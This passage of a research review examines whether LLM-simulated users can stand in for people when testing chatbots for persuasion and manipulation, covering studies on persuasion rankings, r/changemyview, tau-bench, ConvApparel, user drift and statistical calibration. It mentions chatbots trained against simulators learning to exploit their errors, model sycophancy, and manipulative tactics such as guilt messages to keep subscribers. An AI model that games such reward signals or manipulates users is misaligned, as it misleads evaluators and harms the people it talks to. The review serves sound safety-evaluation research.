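The choice of simulated user also changed which persuader looked best. Moore and colleagues tested the naive persuader and five language models on 27 claims. The naive persuader ranked second of six with the ordinary LLM, first with the LLM that saw the linked claims, and last with the Bayesian user. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro looked substantially less persuasive with the Bayesian user than with the other two. Someone who relied on the ordinary LLM could conclude that a one-sentence script was more dangerous than most of the leading models. A chatbot trained to persuade that simulated user might learn to repeat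 itself, which might not work on people.

The ordinary LLMs also had biases that affected the results. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, the LLM with linked claims started at 0.01 in one conversation and rose to 0.93 when the persuader argued in favour. When it started at 0.99 and the persuader argued against, it didn't move. Across all claims, the average gap between matched conversations for and against was 0.236 for the LLM with linked claims, 0.154 for the ordinary LLM and 0.077 for the Bayesian user. A simulated user's bias could therefore make a chatbot look persuasive in a test on one side of an issue and harmless on the other.

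Experiments with real people confirm that a persuader's rank can depend on whom it is persuading. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people and OpenAI's o3 model to win a target over to one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to reveal. The target was first a program that changed its choice only if the new facts suited its fixed values. When persuaders had to ask to find out those values, o3 did no better than chance, while people did moderately well. When human participants replaced the program, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, significantly so if it could see what the participants knew and valued.

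The researchers suggest that o3 succeeded with people through rhetoric, which had no effect on the program. A safety test that used only the program could therefore have made o3 look like a weak persuader. The ordinary LLM-simulated users have the opposite fault, since they respond even to a sentence with no argument.

### Too easily persuaded or too stubborn?

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) shows that researchers cannot safely assume language models always change their minds too easily, and so cannot treat the models' results as an upper limit on how often people would change theirs. The study used older discussions from r/changemyview, where people who post an opinion mark the replies that changed their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's view and one from the same discussion that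 had not. Eight models played the poster and judged every reply separately.

The models were wrong about 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models did poorly partly because the task was hard. They knew nothing about the poster except the post, and other people might not have done much better. The labels are also imperfect, since a poster may be persuaded later in the discussion or change their mind only partly.

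Four of the models were too receptive to the replies, three were too resistant and one was balanced. The true acceptance rate was 50%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%.

Chen and colleagues then asked the same models to predict, as outside observers, whether each reply had changed the poster's view. All eight predicted too few changes of mind. Gemini's acceptance rate fell from about 80% to about 20% on the same posts and replies. The researchers compare the first result to sycophancy, because a model playing the poster faces the argument directly and may be inclined to agree with it.

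The models also responded to different features of the replies than people did. People were more likely to be persuaded by replies that introduced new words and ideas, while the models were more likely to be persuaded by those that stayed close to the original post. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded people 42% of the time and the models 24% of the time, although such replies were rare. Adding appeals to credibility tended to help more with the models than with people. If these differences hold for conversations with chatbots, tests with LLM-simulated users would understate the effect of emotional appeals and overstate the effect of appeals to credibility.

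| Study | The model's task | How it differed from people |
|---|---|---|
| Pohl and colleagues | Update a real person's rating after three comments | Changed more often but by less, and was too neutral |
| Chuang and colleagues | Continue a real person's part in a group discussion | Moved too far towards discussion partners |
| Proma and colleagues | Form an opinion, then see other people's | Changed more, and 11 of 12 models conformed more |
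| Chen and colleagues, as the poster | Judge whether a reply changed its view | Too receptive in four models, too resistant in three |
| Chen and colleagues, as an observer | Judge whether a reply changed the poster's view | Too resistant in all eight models |

In the first three studies, language models revised their opinions too readily. The size of the shifts seems to differ between studies, but small shifts towards other people's views could add up to excessive agreement over several rounds. The observer results are harder to reconcile with the rest. The form of the question may explain some of the conflict, since a model can move one point on a scale without having to declare a change of mind, which a yes-or-no task requires. The studies also used different models, topics and people, so their results don't show how much each factor contributed.

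Researchers therefore can't correct for the problem by dividing every effect by a fixed number. A model's tendency to drift towards neutral opinions could hide the effect of a chatbot that makes people more extreme, and exaggerate the effect of one that makes them more moderate. Changing the model's role in the prompt from player to observer could reverse the error. Researchers would have to base any correction on data from people who received the same messages, and it would apply only to that combination of model, prompt and topic.

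Fine-tuning on human data is more promising, because it made Llama behave much more like Chuang and colleagues' participants. But those participants were talking to each other, not to a chatbot that had learned what worked on them. A chatbot trained against a simulated user will tend to find the messages that exploit the simulation's remaining errors, even if such messages are rare in ordinary conversation. Moore and colleagues propose testing whether persuaders trained on simulated users also succeed with real people, which would reveal these errors.

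## Whether simulated users talk, rate and respond to treatment as people do

Even if a simulated user changed its beliefs exactly as a person does, unrealistic messages or ratings could still mislead researchers by changing what the chatbot does. A chatbot responds to what the user writes, and in training it may earn reward from the user's ratings. The main studies comparing simulated users with people on these points used ordinary tasks, such as changing a flight or buying shoes. They show general habits of simulated users, but none tested manipulation.

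### Customers who are too easy to serve

τ-bench is a widely used test of AI customer service agents. The agent talks to a customer about a flight or an online order and changes records in a database, and a language model normally plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the customer's role to 451 real people. They also had 31 language models play the same customers in the same 165 tasks, always with the same agent.

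| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When the agent made things difficult, people tended to complain, while simulated customers politely tried something else. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8%. It completed fewer tasks with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role instructions, not to greater realism.

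The researchers combined behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best model scored 76.0. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at playing users, so newer models may not solve the problem. In a small trial, the researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to correct the differences they found. Some of its habits became more human, but its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

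The human data are also an imperfect standard. Participants played customers and had no real booking to lose, which may have made their messages shorter or less emotional than a real customer's. The researchers also identified politeness and uncertainty partly by matching words, which is an approximate method.

### When over-positive ratings do damage

After each conversation, participants rated the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations and gave higher scores than the participants did, by 18% of the scale for the overall score and 55% for how human the agent seemed. It gave slightly lower scores than they did for whether the agent had completed the task.

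Simulated users can mislead a system that learns from ratings if they rank replies differently from people, but not if they only rate every reply higher by the same amount. Suppose people rate an honest reply 3.5 out of 5 and a reply that makes them feel guilty 2.5. A simulated user that adds one point to every rating would give them 4.5 and 3.5, so the honest reply would still earn more. But a simulated user that is too polite to mark down the guilt-inducing reply might give them 4.5 and 4.6, and training would then favour a tactic that real people dislike. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned from the best- and worst-rated conversations, so the second error would have affected it but the first would not.

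GPT-5.1's errors varied across questions, which is a reason for concern. However, Zhou and colleagues did not compare its ratings of honest and manipulative replies, and the difference between those ratings would determine what a system learns.

Replacing ratings with an automatic check of the result is also a problem, because its results often differ from people's judgments. τ-bench gives a reward of 1 if the agent leaves the database in the expected state and supplies the required information, and 0 otherwise. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

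### Which model plays the user, and whom it resembles

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shopping tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 playing the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed the simulated customer between two tests could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

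The researchers then recruited people in four countries to do 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. A task's level depended on how many times out of five the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. The mismatch in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers at the same level.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Mismatch | Agent's success rate |
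|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Among Americans of all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. That difference was statistically significant, but the differences between countries were not.

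The study used equal numbers of tasks at each level of the agent's success with simulated customers, from 0% to 100%, so its average success rate with them was exactly 50%. Its average with speakers of Standard American English was almost the same, 50.6%, because errors at different levels cancelled out. The average mismatch between the simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, for example, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants.

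Some of that gap is probably luck. An agent that normally succeeds at a task 30% of the time will still fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks would have gone better in a second simulation too. But every group faced tasks from the same set, so this kind of luck doesn't explain the difference between dialects.

The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated customers, and judged that the user alone was responsible for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. Real people misunderstood things or only partly followed their instructions. A test with simulated users may therefore reveal little about how a chatbot treats someone who is confused, and may be least informative about people whose way of speaking the model imitates badly.

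### A shop assistant designed to annoy people

In a manipulation study, the simulated user has to respond to behaviour that may be missing from its training data. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with clothes shopping. They collected 4,146 conversations between 897 people and two AI assistants, a helpful one and one that misread requests, went off topic and searched the catalogue badly. People reported more frustration and less satisfaction with the unhelpful assistant.

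The researchers built three simulated shoppers from Google's Gemini models. They gave the first only written instructions, also showed the second three similar human conversations at every turn, and fine-tuned the third on human conversations. For the main test, these human conversations were all with the helpful assistant. With the bad assistant, the two shoppers given human conversations became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. In a blog post about the work, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that the shopper with only instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient.

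All three were still easy to recognise as artificial. A classifier trained to tell human conversations from simulated ones gave the simulated ones an average probability of 0.004 of being human. Even a simple program that looked only at words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. A simulated user can therefore have obviously artificial grammar and vocabulary but still react to bad service roughly as people do, and the reaction matters more than the style in a manipulation test.

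Researchers could run the same kind of test for manipulation by training a simulated user on people's conversations with an honest chatbot, then comparing how it and people react to a manipulative chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, in which some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, produced the kind of human data this test would need.

The shopping study also found that outsiders were poor at estimating users' satisfaction. Shoppers rated their own satisfaction at each turn, and those ratings correlated at only 0.165 with a language model's estimates and 0.155 with other people's. The model and the outside raters agreed with each other much more, at 0.579, so a model judge can agree well with human observers without accurately estimating the user's own satisfaction.

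### A treatment that changes the user

Simulated users need to reply realistically and also remain the same people across the conditions of an experiment. In a real experiment, random assignment makes the groups alike on average, and the treatment cannot change who the participants were beforehand. A language model given a short persona fills in the rest of the person from everything in its prompt, including the treatment, so the treatment can change who the model is simulating. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift.

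They give the example of a model playing a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two AI health coaches. The model may play a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and someone less active if the coach speaks more generally. If the less active man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may be easier to please.

The same thing could make a manipulative message look powerful. Suppose researchers test whether a companion chatbot can use guilt to keep a subscriber. The persona is a 45-year-old woman who is thinking of cancelling, and the chatbot either accepts her decision politely or says it will be lost without her. Her willingness to stay, from 0 to 100, depends on whether she lives alone, which the persona doesn't mention.

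| | Polite message | Guilt message |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to stay if she lives alone | 70 | 72 |
| Willingness to stay if she lives with others | 30 | 32 |
| Share of simulated users who live alone | 50% | 80% |
| Average willingness to stay | 50 | 64 |

The guilt message raises willingness by only 2 points for either woman, but the averages differ by 14. The other 12 points arise because the message makes the model more likely to play a woman living alone. Drift can also hide an effect. If the guilt message had led the model to play a woman living alone only 45% of the time, both averages would be 50.

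A hand-written simulated user does not have this problem, because its traits are stored numbers that only the update rule can change.

Lin and colleagues detect drift by asking the simulated user about something the treatment could not have changed, which statisticians call a negative control. Here the question could be "Do you live alone?" The share answering yes should be the same in both conditions, so if it is 50% in one and 80% in the other, the simulated users have drifted.

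Lin and colleagues tested simulated users built on six models. Some simulated users read a statement for or against prioritising border security before answering a survey question about immigration. Others talked to an assistant that praised or criticised a book or film. Before any correction, simulated users in different conditions generally gave different answers to questions the treatment should not have affected, such as their race, citizenship or political party. In the film conversations, the two smallest and oldest models showed very little of this drift. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may drift more because they are better at inferring a person from context.

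The researchers correct for this by filling in the missing traits. They ask simulated users in both conditions about a trait, pick one of the answers at random for each persona, and add it to that persona in both conditions. In the subscription example, about 65% of users in each condition would then live alone. The averages would be 56 and 58, giving the true difference of 2 points. The researchers repeat the process with more traits until the negative controls match closely enough.

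This often reduced drift, but not with every model. Adding general facts such as region, income and education sometimes made drift worse at first, while questions closely related to the topic worked better. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, though that doesn't prove the bias had gone.

Manipulation makes both steps harder. Beliefs and feelings are poor negative controls because a manipulative system tries to change them. They are also risky to add to a persona. For example, the immigration experiment included a question about the user's view of immigration's effect on the local economy, and the border statement might really have changed that view. Fixing it in both conditions could remove part of the true effect. Facts that predate the conversation, such as the user's household or occupation, are safer for both purposes.

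### Seventy experiments and a correlation of 0.85

Despite these problems, language models can predict the results of many experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to the materials from 70 survey experiments. The working paper covers 476 treatment effects and 105,165 real participants. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, and GPT-4's predictions were at least as good as those of human forecasters. According to Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, the study has since appeared in *Nature*.

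Memorisation is unlikely to explain the result, because in the published version correlations stayed high for experiments that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. The correlations were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, but still comparable to those for experts' pooled forecasts.

This is compatible with models' poor record at predicting how a particular person's beliefs will change, because individual errors can cancel out in an average over thousands of people. Gupta's *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (*Science News*, September 2026) reported that "digital twins", simulations built from data about specific people, do not yet reproduce those people's views.

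A high correlation also doesn't show that the simulated effects are the right size. Suppose four messages shift people's opinions by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and simulated users' opinions by 3, 6, 9 and 12. The correlation is 1, but every simulated effect is three times the real one. If the simulated users' opinions instead shifted by 6, 7, 8 and 9 points, the correlation would still be 1, but a message with no effect on people would probably shift the simulated users' opinions by 5 points.

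GPT-4's predictions overestimated the effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) also discusses a test in which Cui and colleagues simulated 156 published studies. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also found statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Such predictions could help a researcher choose which of ten persuasive messages to study first, but they would be of little help in deciding whether any of the ten is strong enough to worry about.

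Even a ranking of methods based on simulated users can be wrong when they do the task differently from people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested two methods for teaching a writing assistant a user's style from their edits. After just one article with GPT-4o as the user, both methods beat an assistant that learned nothing. Among 30 people, only one method showed a significant improvement, and the eight people who used it had mostly just deleted sentences. The sample is too small to establish which method is better, but relying on the simulation would have led to a much more confident conclusion.

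### Resemblance or correction

Hullman and colleagues contrast two ways to justify conclusions about people from simulated data. The first is to show that simulated users resemble people in one setting, then treat the two as interchangeable in a similar setting. The second, statistical calibration, assumes the simulation is wrong and uses human data to estimate by how much.

Simulated users that resemble people in one setting may not resemble them in another. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' ratings of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research became significantly less similar to people's when the scenarios were slightly reworded.

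Small errors can also distort an effect if they differ between conditions. If a simulation rates everyone who talked to a manipulative chatbot 1 point too high and everyone in the control group 1 point too low, its average error is 0, but it overestimates the chatbot's effect by 2 points.

Calibration starts from a large simulated sample and a smaller human one. Suppose 10,000 simulated users talk to a chatbot, and their opinions shift by an average of 12 points. The researchers also recruit 200 people, who shift by 5 points. They then simulate those same 200 people, and the simulated versions shift by 11. In the matched sample the simulation is therefore 11 − 5 = 6 points too high, and the corrected estimate is

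12 − (11 − 5) = 6

The same sum can be written as 5 + (12 − 11), which shows that the simulation contributes only the 1-point difference between the large sample and the matched one. That difference suggests the 200 people may be slightly harder to persuade than the population. If every simulated user had shifted by 20 points more, the answer would still be 6.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

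- The 200 people and the 10,000 simulated profiles come from the same population, or the researchers can reweight one group to match the other.
- Everyone gets the same treatment and answers the same questions, and the same model with the same prompt produces both sets of simulations.
- The model did not learn from these participants' answers.
- The human sample is large enough to estimate the error reliably.

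The method does not assume that the simulation is accurate, but a correction based on 200 people is noisy. If their individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the human average alone has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so this experiment could not distinguish a shift of 5 points from one of 6.

A refined version, prediction-powered inference, therefore uses only part of the simulation's adjustment. The estimate becomes 5 + *λ*(12 − 11), where researchers choose *λ* to make the result as precise as possible. If the simulated shifts are unrelated to the real individuals' shifts, the best *λ* is 0 and the estimate stays at 5.

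The gain in precision depends on how well the simulation predicts differences between individuals, which the 0.85 correlation between experiments does not measure. If simulated and real responses correlate at *ρ* across individuals and simulations are practically unlimited, *n* people give about as much precision as *n*/(1 − *ρ*²) people would without simulation. At a correlation of 0.35, the 200 people would be equivalent to about 228. Matching the precision of 400 people would require a correlation of about 0.71.

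Adding simulated responses to human data has brought only small gains. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which 10,000 human decisions combined with 100,000 simulated ones were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. Better predictions would help, and Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, improved predictions for completely new studies by training models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, offer software that helps researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

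For manipulation, the harder problem is getting a human sample at all. Researchers can ethically expose 200 people to mild persuasion and use the results to calibrate a simulation, but they cannot ethically expose people to a chatbot that encourages delusions or self-harm. If they applied the 6-point correction from the mild chatbot to the dangerous one, they would be assuming that the simulation makes the same error in both cases, with no human data to check this.
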